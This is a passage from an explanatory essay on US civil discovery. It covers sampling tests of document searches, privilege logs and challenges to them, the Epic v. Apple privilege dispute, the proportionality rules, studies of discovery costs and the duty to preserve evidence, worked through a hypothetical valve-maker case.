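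Her decision on the filtering seems right, and she ordered the sides to discuss the strings within 21 days. Her refusal to make LinkedIn disclose the figures is harder to defend. An elusion estimate is the most ordinary evidence of whether a search worked, so the plaintiffs had to prove a deficiency before they could see the number that would reveal one. LinkedIn was already checking samples, so it probably had at least some of the figures, and counts from a random sample reveal nothing about legal strategy. Even the Ahmadia article, whose contributors are wary of compulsory disclosure, says that a party can typically be made to hand over its validation methods and results if the other side challenges them. The plaintiffs also can't rely on the tool's reputation. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools*, Grossman and Cormack noted that as of January 2021 no recognized body certified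 such tools. Results in one collection are also weak evidence of how a tool will perform in the next.

Routine disclosure of sampling results would catch a search like that of the Redgrave reviewers, which missed a third of the relevant documents while appearing to miss none. But it would probably not turn up the valve maker's five missing documents. To find those, the plaintiff needs a sample from the right part of the discarded pile. Suppose the pile includes 3,000 documents from the testing department, and the five are among them. If the company draws its 1,500-document sample from those 3,000 instead of the whole pile, the chance of finding at least one of the five rises from 7 percent to about 97. At the start, the plaintiff does not know enough about the company to choose that department, so she has good reason to spend her early questions on its record systems and on who did what.

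Copies held by outsiders allow a test that the company cannot influence. If the contract laboratory kept 40 emails exchanged with the valve maker about failed tests, and the valve maker produced 22 of them, it produced 55 percent of a set that the plaintiff chose for being damaging. The evidence in *Lively* was of this kind, though nobody needed to calculate a percentage. The test covers only documents that someone sent outside the company, so it would miss a memo from one engineer to another.

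## Checking documents withheld as privileged

Even if the valve maker's search finds the damaging documents, the plaintiff may not see them, because the company's lawyers can withhold some of them as privileged. Suppose the search finds 750 of the 1,000 relevant documents, and the company hands over 450 and withholds 300. The plaintiff then has to decide whether to believe 300 claims of privilege without having read the documents.

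The only real proof that a document is privileged is the document itself, but the company cannot show it to her without giving up the secrecy that the privilege protects. She must either rely on the company's description or persuade someone neutral to read it.

Even honest lawyers have a reason to withhold too much. If a reviewer lets a privileged memo through, the opponent learns the company's legal thinking, and the reviewer will probably hear about the mistake. But the reviewer will probably never hear about an ordinary engineering email that was withheld.

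### What a company may withhold

*Attorney-client privilege* covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but does not protect the underlying facts. The valve maker may withhold an email in which its head of testing asks the in-house lawyer whether cracked castings could make the company liable. The head of testing must still answer questions about whether the castings cracked, and sending the test report to the lawyer does not make the report privileged.

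The other main ground for withholding documents is work product, a protection that comes from *Hickman v. Taylor*. It covers material that a party or its lawyer prepares because it expects litigation, such as a study of the burst valve done for the lawsuit.

Many emails mix legal and business matters, since in-house lawyers also advise on prices, products and publicity. Federal courts commonly ask whether an email's primary purpose was legal advice. Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not make it privileged, although Google trained employees to add lawyers to sensitive messages.

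### The log and the challenge

Under Rule 26(b)(5)(A), a party that withholds a relevant document as privileged must say so, and must describe the document well enough for others to assess the claim without revealing the protected content. Lawyers usually do this in a privilege log with one line for each document. The valve maker's might include these entries:

| Entry | From | To | Description |
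|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Outside lawyer | In-house lawyer | Letter giving legal advice about the claim |
| 42 | Head of testing | In-house lawyer | Email requesting legal advice about valve tests |
| 43 | Head of testing | Director of engineering, copy to in-house lawyer | Email reflecting legal advice about valve tests |
| 44 | Test engineer | Contract laboratory | Email prepared at the request of counsel |

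Entry 41 is almost certainly privileged and entry 42 probably is. The description of entry 43 would fit a summary of the lawyer's advice, but it would also fit a statement that 11 of 40 castings cracked and that the company should ship them anyway. Entry 44 lists no lawyer and went to an outsider, so the company will have to explain why it is confidential.

If the plaintiff doubts an entry and the company will not withdraw it, she can file a motion to compel. The company must then prove its claim, often by submitting a sworn statement from a lawyer about how the document came to be written. A judge who finds the log too vague usually orders a better one. Judges can also treat the privilege as lost, but they seldom do. In 2005 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let stand a ruling that a railroad had forfeited its claims by serving its log five months late.

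### Testing a sample

A judge who has other cases will not want to read 300 documents, so the two sides may ask for a ruling on a sample. Suppose that the judge draws 30 of the valve maker's 300 documents at random, reads them, and finds that 12 are not privileged. That is 40 percent, which suggests that the company wrongly withheld about 120 of the 300. The usual formula for a 95 percent range is

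0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 30) = 0.40 ± 0.175

or between 22.5 and 57.5 percent. The number wrongly withheld is therefore probably between about 67 and 173. The range is wide, but even its lower end means that more than a fifth of the claims are bad, which would justify ordering the company to review all 300 again.

This works only if neither side chooses the 30. Suppose 120 of the claims are bad. The company would put forward letters from its outside lawyers, like entry 41, and none would fail. The plaintiff would pick documents on which a lawyer was merely copied, like entry 43, and perhaps 27 would fail. Scaled up to the whole log, the company's sample would give an estimate of zero bad claims, and the plaintiff's would give 270.

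Letting each side choose 15 documents does not solve the problem. The company's 15 would all pass and perhaps 14 of the plaintiff's would fail, giving an estimate of 140 bad claims. That is close to the truth, but if only 40 claims were bad, the plaintiff could still find 14 of them, and the estimate would still be 140. If the company withdraws its claim to a document after learning that the judge will read it, that document should count as a failure, so that the company cannot improve the result after the draw.

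Like an elusion test, though, a random sample is a poor way to find particular documents. If 6 of the 20 damaging documents are among the 300, a random 30 has about a 53 percent chance of containing none of them. The plaintiff's suspicions are a better guide to finding them. She should ask for a random sample to measure how reliable the log is, and for a separate review of the entries she finds suspicious.

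### When a judge will read the documents

The plaintiff has no automatic right to in camera review. In the leading case, *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Internal Revenue Service was investigating the tax returns of L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, and sought recordings that the church claimed were privileged. Privilege does not protect communications that further a future crime or fraud, and the question was whether a judge could listen to the recordings to check for such communications.

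The Supreme Court allows a judge to privately review documents withheld as privileged to decide whether the crime-fraud exception applies, but only if the party asking first presents facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe, in good faith, that the review may turn up evidence of the crime or fraud. The Court feared that without this requirement, parties would use judges to carry out groundless fishing expeditions. Even when a party meets it, the judge can decide whether to do the review, considering how much there is to read, how important it is to the case, and how likely the review is to show that the exception applies.

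Civil courts have borrowed this test for ordinary privilege disputes. In a 1992 grand jury case, the Ninth Circuit required a reasonable, good-faith belief that inspection may show that the material is not privileged, and trial judges in that circuit apply the same standard in civil suits. The valve plaintiff could meet it with entry 44, which names no lawyer, or with the contract laboratory's copy of an email that the log describes as legal advice but that is actually about delivery dates. This threshold is easier to meet than the one for inspecting an opponent's search, partly because a log gives her specific items to question.

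Judges can't practically read every withheld document when there are tens of thousands. At one minute each, 57,000 documents would take 950 hours. In *Affinity Credit Union v. Apple*, where the plaintiffs challenged tens of thousands of log entries, the court said it lacked the resources to resolve the dispute. It also ordered Apple to list redacted documents in its log after seeing a redaction it found concerning.

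When there are many documents to check, the court can appoint a *special master*, usually an experienced lawyer or retired judge, whom the parties normally pay. The master rules on each document, and either side can take objections to the judge. The plaintiff gets a neutral check on every privilege claim, but the process is slow and expensive, which a company that wants delay may not mind.

### Listing documents by category

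Privilege logs also take a lot of time to write. If a lawyer needs six minutes to describe each document, a log of 300 documents takes 30 hours and a log of 57,000 takes 5,700 hours. Some courts therefore accept a *categorical log*, which describes groups of documents, such as "170 letters and emails between the company and its outside lawyers after the lawsuit began". The federal courts in Manhattan and Brooklyn presume that grouping is proper when the same reason for claiming privilege applies to many documents.

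For those 170 documents a category is enough, and many parties agree not to log such material at all. A category such as "130 emails with in-house counsel about valve testing" is much less useful, because it would hide the difference between entries 42 and 43 and leave the plaintiff with little evidence to meet the *Zolin* threshold. A sensible compromise is to use categories for outside lawyers and individual entries for everyone else. Software can fill in the dates, senders and recipients, so lawyers need to write descriptions only for the entries the plaintiff questions.

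### Accidental disclosure

Companies have had good reason to be cautious, because some courts used to hold that a company that accidentally produced a privileged memo lost the protection for that memo, and sometimes for everything else on the same subject. Under Rule 502 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 2008, an accidental disclosure in a federal case does not waive the privilege if the company took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. The company notifies the recipient, who must return, destroy or set aside the copies and can ask a judge to decide whether the privilege claim is valid.

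Apple tried to take back a document in this way in 2021, in a lawsuit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, had brought over Apple's App Store rules. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order*, the document was a nine-page slide deck about legal challenges to the App Store around the world. To assess Apple's claim, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson read the deck in private, along with the email it came with and a declaration from one of Apple's lawyers.

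Rule 502(d) offers more certainty by letting a federal judge order that disclosures made in the case do not waive privilege, there or in any other federal or state proceeding. The company then need not prove later that it was careful. An agreement between the two sides binds only them unless a judge puts it in an order. Under such an order, the valve maker can take back a privileged email, so it has much less honest reason to withhold doubtful ones. But it still has a dishonest reason to withhold damaging emails, whether or not they are privileged.

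### The amendments of December 2025

Since December 1, 2025, parties must discuss at their first conference how and when they will describe the documents they withhold, and they must report their views to the judge. The judge can then set the timing and method in the scheduling order. U.S. Courts' *John Facciola and Jonathan Redgrave (23-CV-A)*, the page for one of the suggestions behind the change, records that the Advisory Committee approved the final text in April 2024 and that the Supreme Court adopted it a year later. Facciola is a retired magistrate judge, and Redgrave's law firm later ran the language-model test on the opioid records.

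In its notes, the committee conceded that logs can be expensive and still fail to show whether a claim is justified, and that some parties withhold too much. It recommended starting early and logging in stages, because a log that arrives near the end of discovery leaves little time to contest it. Groups representing defendants wanted the rule to favor logging by category, while many plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to keep document-by-document entries. The amended rule leaves the choice to the two sides and the judge.

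Both sides can fairly complain about the amendment: defendants may still have to pay for thousands of useless log entries, and plaintiffs get no penalty for bad privilege claims. The parties also have to agree on a method before anyone has seen the documents, so they may choose categories that later prove too broad. An early plan would protect the plaintiff better if it included checking a random sample of the privilege claims. The rule does not require this, but a judge can order it.

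### Epic v. Apple

The dispute between Epic and Apple tested most of these checks on a large scale. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting app developers from directing customers to other ways to pay. In January 2024 Apple began allowing links to outside websites but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made through them, compared with its usual 30 percent inside apps. Epic asked the judge to hold Apple in civil contempt for disobeying the order.

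During a hearing that May, Gonzalez Rogers came to suspect that Apple's witnesses were defending the commission with reasons invented for the lawsuit. She ordered Apple to produce every document about how it had made the decision. According to her order of April 30, 2025, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Apple said by the end of September 2024 that it had reviewed 1.5 million documents and produced about 89,000. It had claimed privilege over more than a third of the responsive documents.

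Epic cited 11 documents as examples of overreach. Hixson read them and largely rejected Apple's claims. At a hearing in December, he told Apple's lawyer that "these meritless arguments" caused him concern (Atkins, 2024, *Antitrust Judge Rips Apple's 'Meritless' Doc Privilege Claims*). Apple offered to re-review all 57,000 documents for which it had claimed privilege in whole or in part. A month later it had finished only 21,000 (Atkins, 2025, *Epic Slams Apple's 'Deeply Disturbing' Doc Review Delays*).

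Apple withdrew about 42.1 percent of its claims. It conceded that some other documents fell within Hixson's ruling on the 11 examples, though it still maintained that they were privileged. Including those documents, the share rises to 55.9 percent. Three special masters hired by the parties reviewed the rest. According to early results in the order, as of January 31 (the order prints 2024, evidently meaning 2025), they had upheld 89.1 percent of the remaining claims, rejected 10.1 percent and partly rejected 0.8 percent.

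If the special masters' early rate held for all the remaining documents, about 60 percent of Apple's original claims failed at least in part, since 10.9 percent of the remaining 44.1 percent adds roughly 5 points. Epic's 11 examples would have suggested that nearly all the claims were bad. They persuaded a judge that something was wrong, as intended, but could not be used to estimate how many claims were bad. The special masters' results also show that a company's own lawyers can remove most of the bad claims in a second review when they expect a neutral reader to check their work.

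### What Apple's documents revealed

The documents Apple released were central to the case. In May 2023 its staff compared two ways of obeying the injunction. One charged no commission but restricted where links could appear, which they estimated could cost Apple between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The other charged a 27 percent commission and let developers place links freely, at an estimated cost of tens of millions. Apple adopted the 27 percent commission together with the restrictions on links. Its records also showed that it expected few developers to use the links, because processing their own payments would cost them more than the 3 percentage points they saved in commission.

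Apple had told the court that it based the commission on a consultant's report. But the report was dated January 2024, and Gonzalez Rogers found that Apple had chosen the rate in July 2023. She also found that its vice president of finance, Alex Roman, had lied under oath. She held Apple in contempt and asked federal prosecutors to consider whether criminal contempt proceedings against Apple and Roman were appropriate.

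Some of the privilege claims looked weak on a first reading of the documents. In one email marked "Privileged and Confidential", a lawyer sent chief executive Tim Cook new wording for the warning that customers would see before leaving an app. The email contained no legal advice. In another exchange, an in-house lawyer asked colleagues to change the label on a set of slides from "Prepared at the Request of Counsel" to "Prepared at the Request of External Counsel". The slides were mostly business analysis.

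Apple said that it had acted in good faith under a tight deadline. It blamed its outside document reviewers and Epic's broad search requests, and argued that Epic had not objected to its privilege claims until months after the first log. Gonzalez Rogers replied that almost all the mistakes favored withholding. An honest but cautious reviewer would also tend to withhold too much, so this pattern alone is weak evidence of bad faith. The relabeled slides and Apple's defense of its claims until a judge ordered otherwise are stronger evidence.

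Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to pay the full cost of the masters' review and Epic's legal fees on the issue through about mid-May 2025 for its abuse of privilege. This is probably a weak deterrent, because she concluded that for Apple "delay equaled profits", and legal fees are small compared with the revenue in Apple's estimates. The 2025 amendments might not have prevented the dispute either, because she demanded these documents almost four years after the lawsuit began, long after the first planning conference.

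The review of individual documents continued after her order. On May 16, 2025, Hixson ruled on dozens of objections to the masters' decisions in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For several documents, he let Apple black out a single sentence or message and ordered it to produce the rest. Both sides then asked Gonzalez Rogers to review his rulings, according to the Daily Journal's *Privilege battle brews in Apple-Epic dispute* (2025).

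### The appeals

The Apple ruling alarmed other companies. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Ruling Raises Business Fear of Legal Privileges Eroding* (2025) reports that two groups told the Ninth Circuit that the decision threatened in-house lawyers in industries where legal and business advice overlap. The concern is reasonable, since employees who cannot predict whether a conversation is protected may stop asking for legal advice. Apple urged the court to adopt a more generous test from the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which protects a communication if legal advice is one of its primary purposes.

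The Ninth Circuit declined in December 2025, saying that the choice of test would matter only in close cases and this was not one. The two presentations it discussed in detail each began with a slide about the injunction and then analyzed how different responses would affect revenue. Apple argued that the injunction had prompted them, but the court held that this did not make them legal advice. By the same reasoning, the valve maker could not withhold its estimate of what a recall would cost merely because a lawsuit had prompted it.

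The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but reversed the complete ban on commissions for purchases made through links, and sent the commission issue back to Gonzalez Rogers. On June 30, the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a court can hold a party in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct (U.S. Supreme Court, *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc*, 2026). It will hear argument on January 11, 2027, according to The News' *Apple vs Epic*. The question it accepted does not cover the privilege rulings.

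## What discovery costs and how courts limit it

Apple reviewed 1.5 million documents to answer one order about a commission. Almost every protection for a requesting party, from a wider search to a neutral review of privilege claims, requires someone to read more documents. In American courts, the party that holds the documents normally pays for that reading. Federal judges limit the expense mainly through the proportionality test in Rule 26(b)(1).

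### The six factors

Since December 1, 2015, parties in federal cases have been able to demand only information that is relevant, not privileged and "proportional to the needs of the case". Corporate Counsel Business Journal sets out the six factors that judges weigh. In the valve case they might look like this:

| Factor | In the valve case |
|---|---|
| Importance of the issues at stake | The same valves may still be in use near other people |
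| Amount in controversy | Between $2 million and $5 million |
| Parties' relative access to the information | The company holds nearly all of it |
| Parties' resources | A manufacturer against one injured person |
| Importance of the discovery in resolving the issues | High for test reports, low for sales calendars |
| Whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit | Depends on the cost of the search and what it might find |

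No factor automatically outweighs the others, so an expensive search can be proportionate in a civil rights case that is worth little money.

Advocate's *Proportionality and necessity under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)* traces proportionality to 1983. Before 2015, it worked as a separate limit. The plaintiff could ask for anything relevant, and the company could then ask the judge to cut back a request whose burden outweighed its benefit. The law firm Skadden (2016) says the requesting side often replied by citing the rule's phrase about discovery "reasonably calculated" to lead to admissible evidence. In 2015 the Advisory Committee deleted that phrase, because some lawyers had wrongly used it to define what they could demand, and moved the proportionality factors into the definition of what parties can request. Allman (2020), a former corporate general counsel, notes that the committee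 also put the amount in controversy second on the list of factors and added a new one, the parties' relative access to information.

The new wording raised the question of who has to prove proportionality. If it is part of the definition of what the valve plaintiff may request, she might have to prove it for documents she has never seen. A federal court in Texas addressed the question six days after the amendment, in *Carr v. State Farm*. According to K&L Gates' *Court Applies Amended Rule 26* (2015), the court concluded that the burdens on the party resisting discovery had not fundamentally changed.

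The court relied partly on the committee's notes. Under those notes, a party that calls a search too burdensome should explain why, because it usually knows far more about the burden, and a party that calls the information important should be able to explain how it bears on the case. The valve maker should therefore say how many documents the search would cover and what reading them would cost, and the plaintiff should say what she expects them to show. The law firm Paul Hastings quotes a judge who described this as "a shared responsibility on all the parties".

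### What each side feared, and how judges ruled

The amendments grew out of a 2010 conference at Duke University, where about 200 lawyers, judges and professors discussed how well the federal rules were working, according to Judicature's *The Nuts and Bolts of the 2015 Discovery Amendments*. In the *Litigation Cost Survey of Major Companies* (2010), Lawyers for Civil Justice and two co-sponsoring business groups told the conference that litigation costs, especially for discovery, threatened to exceed the amount in dispute in all but the largest cases. Milberg and Hausfeld, two law firms that represent plaintiffs, replied in a paper the same year that lawyers who understood the existing rules could save a great deal of money, and that those who didn't were blaming the rules for their own failings.

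The committee received more than 2,000 comments on its published draft amendments. Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies' *Guidelines and Practices for Implementing the 2015 Discovery Amendments to Achieve Proportionality* (2015) records concern that some of the factors were ambiguous. Plaintiffs' lawyers feared that companies would call every request disproportionate. Some people predicted that the change would matter most in class actions, where one person sues on behalf of many and the company holds most of the evidence.

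Early rulings under the amended rule varied. *Scope of Discovery* (2018), in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, describes an Arizona court that analyzed relevance and proportionality separately, while other courts focused on relevance much as before. The law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes an Indiana court as saying that the committee changed the rule "to rein in popular notions that anything relevant should be produced". Six months after the amendment, the law firm Paul Hastings found that many of the fears about it had not come true and that courts were still applying the older case law.

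*Application of the New “Proportionality” Discovery Rule in Class Actions: Much Ado About Nothing* (2018) is the widest review of rulings among these. It covers all of the roughly 135 published opinions that applied the new rule to class actions between December 2015 and April 2018, and finds that the rule had little effect. Judges were especially liberal in allowing discovery about whether a case could proceed as a class action, and the paper attributes many of the results to weak lawyering. It describes its analysis as anecdotal rather than empirical.

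Studies like this show only how judges decide the disputes that reach them. If the valve plaintiff's lawyer now asks for four engineers' mailboxes instead of ten because ten might look disproportionate, no judge rules on the six she gave up and no opinion mentions them. The amendment could have reduced discovery considerably this way without changing the case law.

### What an ordinary case costs

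The best-known figures on ordinary cases come from the Federal Judicial Center, which also ran the 1997 attorney survey. For *National, Case-Based Civil Rules Survey*, Lee and Willging (2009) questioned attorneys in federal civil cases that ended in the last quarter of 2008, and about 47 percent replied. The figures below cover cases with at least one kind of discovery. "Cost" means everything the client or law firm spent on the lawsuit, including attorneys' fees, not only discovery. "Stakes" means the difference between the best and worst outcomes the client could reasonably expect.

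| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 10th percentile | $1,600 | $5,000 |
| Total cost, median | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost, 95th percentile | $280,000 | $300,000 |
| Median cost with no request for electronic records | $8,126 | $15,000 |
| Median cost with such a request | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Discovery as a share of total cost, median | 20% | 27% |
| Discovery cost as a share of the stakes, median | 1.6% | 3.3% |
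| Discovery cost as a share of the stakes, 95th percentile | 25% | 30.5% |

A defendant with the median total cost and the median share for discovery would have spent about $5,400 on discovery. This figure is rough, since the case with the median total cost may not have the median discovery share. More than half of the attorneys thought discovery had cost the right amount for the stakes, although many of them had earned the fees that made up the cost.

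These answers also suggest that Sobel's uninjured plaintiff, who sues to extract a settlement from a company that would rather pay than search, is not typical. About half of the attorneys said that the cost of discovery had no effect on the chance of settling, and 30 percent of defendants' attorneys said that it had raised the chance. Only 2.8 percent of defendants' attorneys said that the case would not have settled without that cost, though a few percent of all federal cases is still a lot of cases.

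Costs had grown mostly in the most expensive cases. Adjusted for inflation, the defendants' median was about the same as in the 1997 survey, but their 95th percentile was 50 percent higher. Lee and Willging caution that two surveys are too few to establish a trend. The Bolch Judicial Institute's *National Case-Based Survey of Counsel Regarding Discovery, Electronic Discovery, Litigation Practices* (2019) repeated many of the questions ten years later, but only 91 attorneys replied, too few to support any conclusion.

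*Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation* (National Center for State Courts, 2013) notes that attorneys often refuse to give cost figures, citing client confidentiality. The Center therefore asked how many hours lawyers spend on each stage of a case and estimated the cost from those hours. Its medians, reprinted in Hannaford-Agor's *Benefits and Costs of Civil Justice Reform*, range from $43,238 for a car accident case to $122,140 for a malpractice case. They are higher than the federal medians at least partly because they include the cost of a trial, which most lawsuits never reach.

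### What a very large case costs

For RAND's *Where the Money Goes* (2012), Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras collected figures on electronic discovery costs from eight very large companies. Each company chose at least five of its own cases, and 57 had usable data. Review, in which people read documents to decide whether they are relevant or privileged, took 73 percent of the money in the typical case. Processing, which means removing duplicates and converting files, took 19 percent, and collecting the files took 8 percent. GW Law's *Discovery Cost Projections*, a later guide for judges and lawyers, gives similar shares of 68 percent for review, 19 for processing and 13 for collection, but warns that the cost per document or per gigabyte can vary tenfold or even a hundredfold.

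RAND's percentages show how large companies divide their spending on electronic discovery, but not how often lawsuits are expensive. Pace and Zakaras state that the companies and cases they studied are not a representative sample. The percentages also exclude what companies spend preserving records that nobody collects.

The business groups' survey was meant to persuade. In the letter inviting companies to take part, the top lawyers of Exxon Mobil, Ford, Microsoft and others said that the most important task was to "help lay a foundation for change" in the rules. Of the 200 largest American companies, 37 answered at least some of the questions, and those with the worst experiences had the most reason to reply. Health care and insurance companies, which spend nearly three times as large a share of their revenue on litigation as the others, were overrepresented among the respondents.

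The survey's discovery questions covered only cases that cost more than $250,000 in outside fees and expenses. That is close to Lee and Willging's 95th percentile for defendants, so the survey left out the great majority of ordinary lawsuits. The groups reported that the average company spent between $621,880 and $2,993,567 on discovery per case from 2006 to 2008. The higher figure is the average for 2006, when only four companies answered. One of them reported $9,759,900 per case, and the other three averaged about $738,000.

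The survey's most quoted finding is that companies produced an average of 4,980,441 pages in major cases that went to trial in 2008, of which 4,772, or about one in a thousand, became exhibits. But Lee and Willging found that lawyers also use documents to question witnesses and decide what a case is worth. In the valve case, the 20 damaging documents would be a small part of any production, so the ratio would make the production look wasteful even if those documents decided the case.

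Some cases are enormous. *Find Out How Much Samsung Paid for eDiscovery*, a post by Logikcull, which sells discovery software, reports that Samsung paid one vendor $13.1 million over 20 months in a patent fight with Apple. The vendor processed 11.1 million documents, and Samsung produced 8 percent of them. Most of the money went to processing, production and hosting, so the lawyers' review of the documents would have cost extra.

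### How both sides can be right about cost

Suppose that discovery costs $5,000 in each of 99 lawsuits and $3 million in the hundredth. The median cost is $5,000, but the average is about $35,000 because the most expensive case accounts for 86 percent of the total.

A plaintiffs' lawyer who says discovery is cheap in a typical case can be right, and so can a company that is often in the hundredth case and says discovery costs it millions. Halving every search would save $2,500 in most of these cases but might miss documents the plaintiffs needed. Judges could control most of the spending by closely managing only the hundredth case. Real costs are also uneven, though the figures above do not show how much of the total comes from the largest cases. In Lee and Willging's survey, a defendant at the 95th percentile spent 15 times as much on the whole lawsuit as the median defendant.

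Writers on both sides often mix the two kinds of figure. The business groups cite an estimate of $3.5 million for electronic discovery in a "typical mid-size" lawsuit. It comes from *Electronic Discovery*, a report by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. Two of the pages the groups cite are under the heading "A Reality-Based Example", so the figure seems to describe an illustration rather than an average of real cases. Hubbard's *Preservation Costs Survey Final Report* (2014) puts the $3.5 million beside Lee and Willging's $20,000 and calls both discovery costs, although the $20,000 covers the entire lawsuit. Law Department Management Blog's *Two numbers about discovery costs and total litigation costs, with circumspection* criticizes an article for putting an average of $3 million per case next to document review's share of 70 to 80 percent, as if review typically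 cost over $2 million.

### Cheaper review

RAND thought that many of the complaints would fade if the cost of review fell by about three quarters, to match the cost of processing. Pace and Zakaras saw little hope of saving that much by hiring cheaper lawyers or having them read faster. The fastest credible speed they found was a hundred documents an hour. They had more hope for software that learns from lawyers' decisions, though none of the eight companies was using it to review documents.

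Language models now make cuts of that size plausible. In the Redgrave test on opioid records, replacing the conventional review with a language model cut human time by 98 percent. But the model selected about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents. If lawyers read all of those for privilege, at 50 an hour, they would need another 200 hours, and the reduction in human time would be about 80 percent.

Cutting review hours reduces the total bill by a smaller proportion, because the vendor charges for the software and the other stages cost as much as before. Using the GW Law guide's figures for each stage's share of the bill, an 80 percent cut in the cost of review would reduce the total by 54 percent, before paying for the software. Some of the savings may also disappear, because plaintiffs can reasonably ask for more documents once each one costs less to read. Faster review also does not reduce the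 procedural work that respondents to the English survey of 2025–26 mainly blamed for rising costs.

### Who pays

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, win or lose. The producing party also normally pays to find, review and hand over what its opponent requests. The Supreme Court stated this presumption in 1978 in *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders*, but added that judges can protect a party from undue expense, for example by making the requesting party pay. IAALS's *Allocating the Costs of Discovery* reports that in *Rowe Entertainment v. William Morris Agency*, one party estimated that using its backup tapes to answer a single request could cost as much as $9.75 million.

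The 2015 amendments confirmed that judges can allocate expenses when they issue a protective order, but judges seem to do so rarely. The companies in the business groups' survey reported more than 743 disputes over electronic discovery between 2004 and 2009, and a judge shifted the cost in one of them.

Lawyers for Civil Justice wanted to reverse the presumption, so that each party would pay for the discovery it requests. A plaintiff who had to pay $50,000 to find a document worth $5,000 to her case would not ask for it. But the injured valve plaintiff might then be unable to afford documents worth millions to her case. The valve maker would also lose much of its reason to keep its files in order, since its opponents would pay for searching them.

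The existing rule works best when both sides hold many documents. If two manufacturers sue each other, each knows that an excessive request will probably bring one in return, and both can save money by agreeing on limits. The injured plaintiff has little for the valve maker to search, so she can make expensive requests without much fear of retaliation. But only the company knows what a search would really cost, and it can exaggerate. The factor on relative access to information addresses such cases, and the committee accepts in its notes that the heavier burden properly falls on the side with more information. A judge can also test the company's estimate by asking for a hit report or the vendor's quote.

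### Whether to search one more archive

Suppose the valve maker has already searched its main files, and the plaintiff learns of an old archive with another 50,000 documents. A reviewer who costs $100 an hour and reads 50 documents an hour costs $2 a document, so reviewing the archive would cost $100,000. Suppose also that a damaging document in the archive would raise the award by $3 million. If there is a 5 percent chance that the archive holds one, the search is worth 0.05 × $3 million, or $150,000, and the judge should order it. At 3 percent, the search is worth $90,000 and the judge should refuse. The break-even chance is $100,000 divided by $3 million, or about 3.3 percent.

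The two sides would not reach these answers on their own. The plaintiff does not pay for the review, so even a 1 percent chance at the $3 million is worth $30,000 to her. The company would lose the $3 million, so it would oppose even a free search. Neither side has a reason to ask whether the search is worth its total cost, so a judge has to decide.

The reviewers may also miss the document. If they find only 64 percent of relevant documents, as the reviewers in the Redgrave test did, a 5 percent chance falls to 3.2 percent, and the search is worth $96,000, less than its $100,000 cost. With the language model, which found 88 percent, the search is worth $132,000. The model also makes the search cheaper. If review cost $20,000 instead of $100,000, a 0.7 percent chance would justify it, before allowing for missed documents.

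This arithmetic leaves out the effect on the company's behavior before anyone sues. A valve maker that expects its archives to stay closed has less reason to recall a valve after a failed test, and more reason to keep its worst records where they are expensive to search. The arithmetic also leaves out other lawsuits. If the same model of valve has injured ten people, and each has a 3 percent chance of gaining $3 million from the archive, ten judges looking at one case each would all refuse the search. Together the ten claims make the search worth $900,000, and the company would only have to review the archive once.

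The biggest difficulty is that nobody knows whether the chance is 5 percent or 3 percent. A random sample won't settle it. Reading 500 of the 50,000 documents would cost $1,000, but if there is one damaging document, the sample has only a 1 percent chance of including it. The sample can show what kind of archive it is, though, and whose files are in it. Suppose that it turns up 50 documents from the testing department, which suggests that about 5,000 of the 50,000 came from there, and that most of the 5 percent chance lies in those:

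| Part of the archive | Documents | Cost of review | Chance of a damaging document | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing department | 5,000 | $10,000 | 4% | $120,000 |
| Everyone else | 45,000 | $90,000 | 1% | $30,000 |
| Whole archive | 50,000 | $100,000 | 5% | $150,000 |

The archive passes the test as a whole, but 90 percent of it would fail if judged separately. The judge should order the company to review the testing department's files, and let the plaintiff request the rest later if something in those files gives a reason to search it.

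## Preserving evidence and penalizing its loss

A judge can order the valve maker to search its old archive, but the search will not find what the company has already deleted. Most deletion is innocent. Companies clear out old mailboxes to save money and protect private information, and some chat programs erase messages automatically. Courts have to distinguish routine deletion from deliberate destruction of evidence, and decide how to treat companies that were merely careless.

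### When the duty to preserve begins

In American federal courts, judges' decisions have established that a party must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Rule 37(e), the current rule on lost electronic records, left this duty in place and did not create a new one, according to Grimm (2015), a federal judge who worked on the rule.

To decide when the duty began, judges should consider how far the party was on notice that a lawsuit was likely and that the information would be relevant to it, according to the Advisory Committee's notes on the rule, which the website e-Discovery Team reprints. Judges should also avoid hindsight, because the first signs of a dispute often reveal little about what the lawsuit will cover. For the valve maker, the duty probably begins when it hears that a valve has burst and injured someone. A failed test several years earlier would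 probably not trigger the duty, so the company may have lawfully deleted the report before the accident.

Reed Smith's *Routine Video Overwriting Defeats Spoliation Claim in Workplace Discrimination Suit* describes a February 2026 case in which an employee of a senior living facility emailed his employer about a dispute with a co-worker. Nearly a year later, he sued for discrimination and complained that the employer had not kept its surveillance video. The court found nothing in the email that suggested discrimination and rejected his claim about the video.

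The duty to preserve evidence can also begin before a company sends a hold notice. In May 2026, a Delaware judge, J. Travis Laster, ruled on lost messages in a lawsuit over the merger of the wrestling company WWE with a larger entertainment group. He held that sophisticated parties should foresee such a lawsuit because mergers so often lead to one, according to Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander in *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*.

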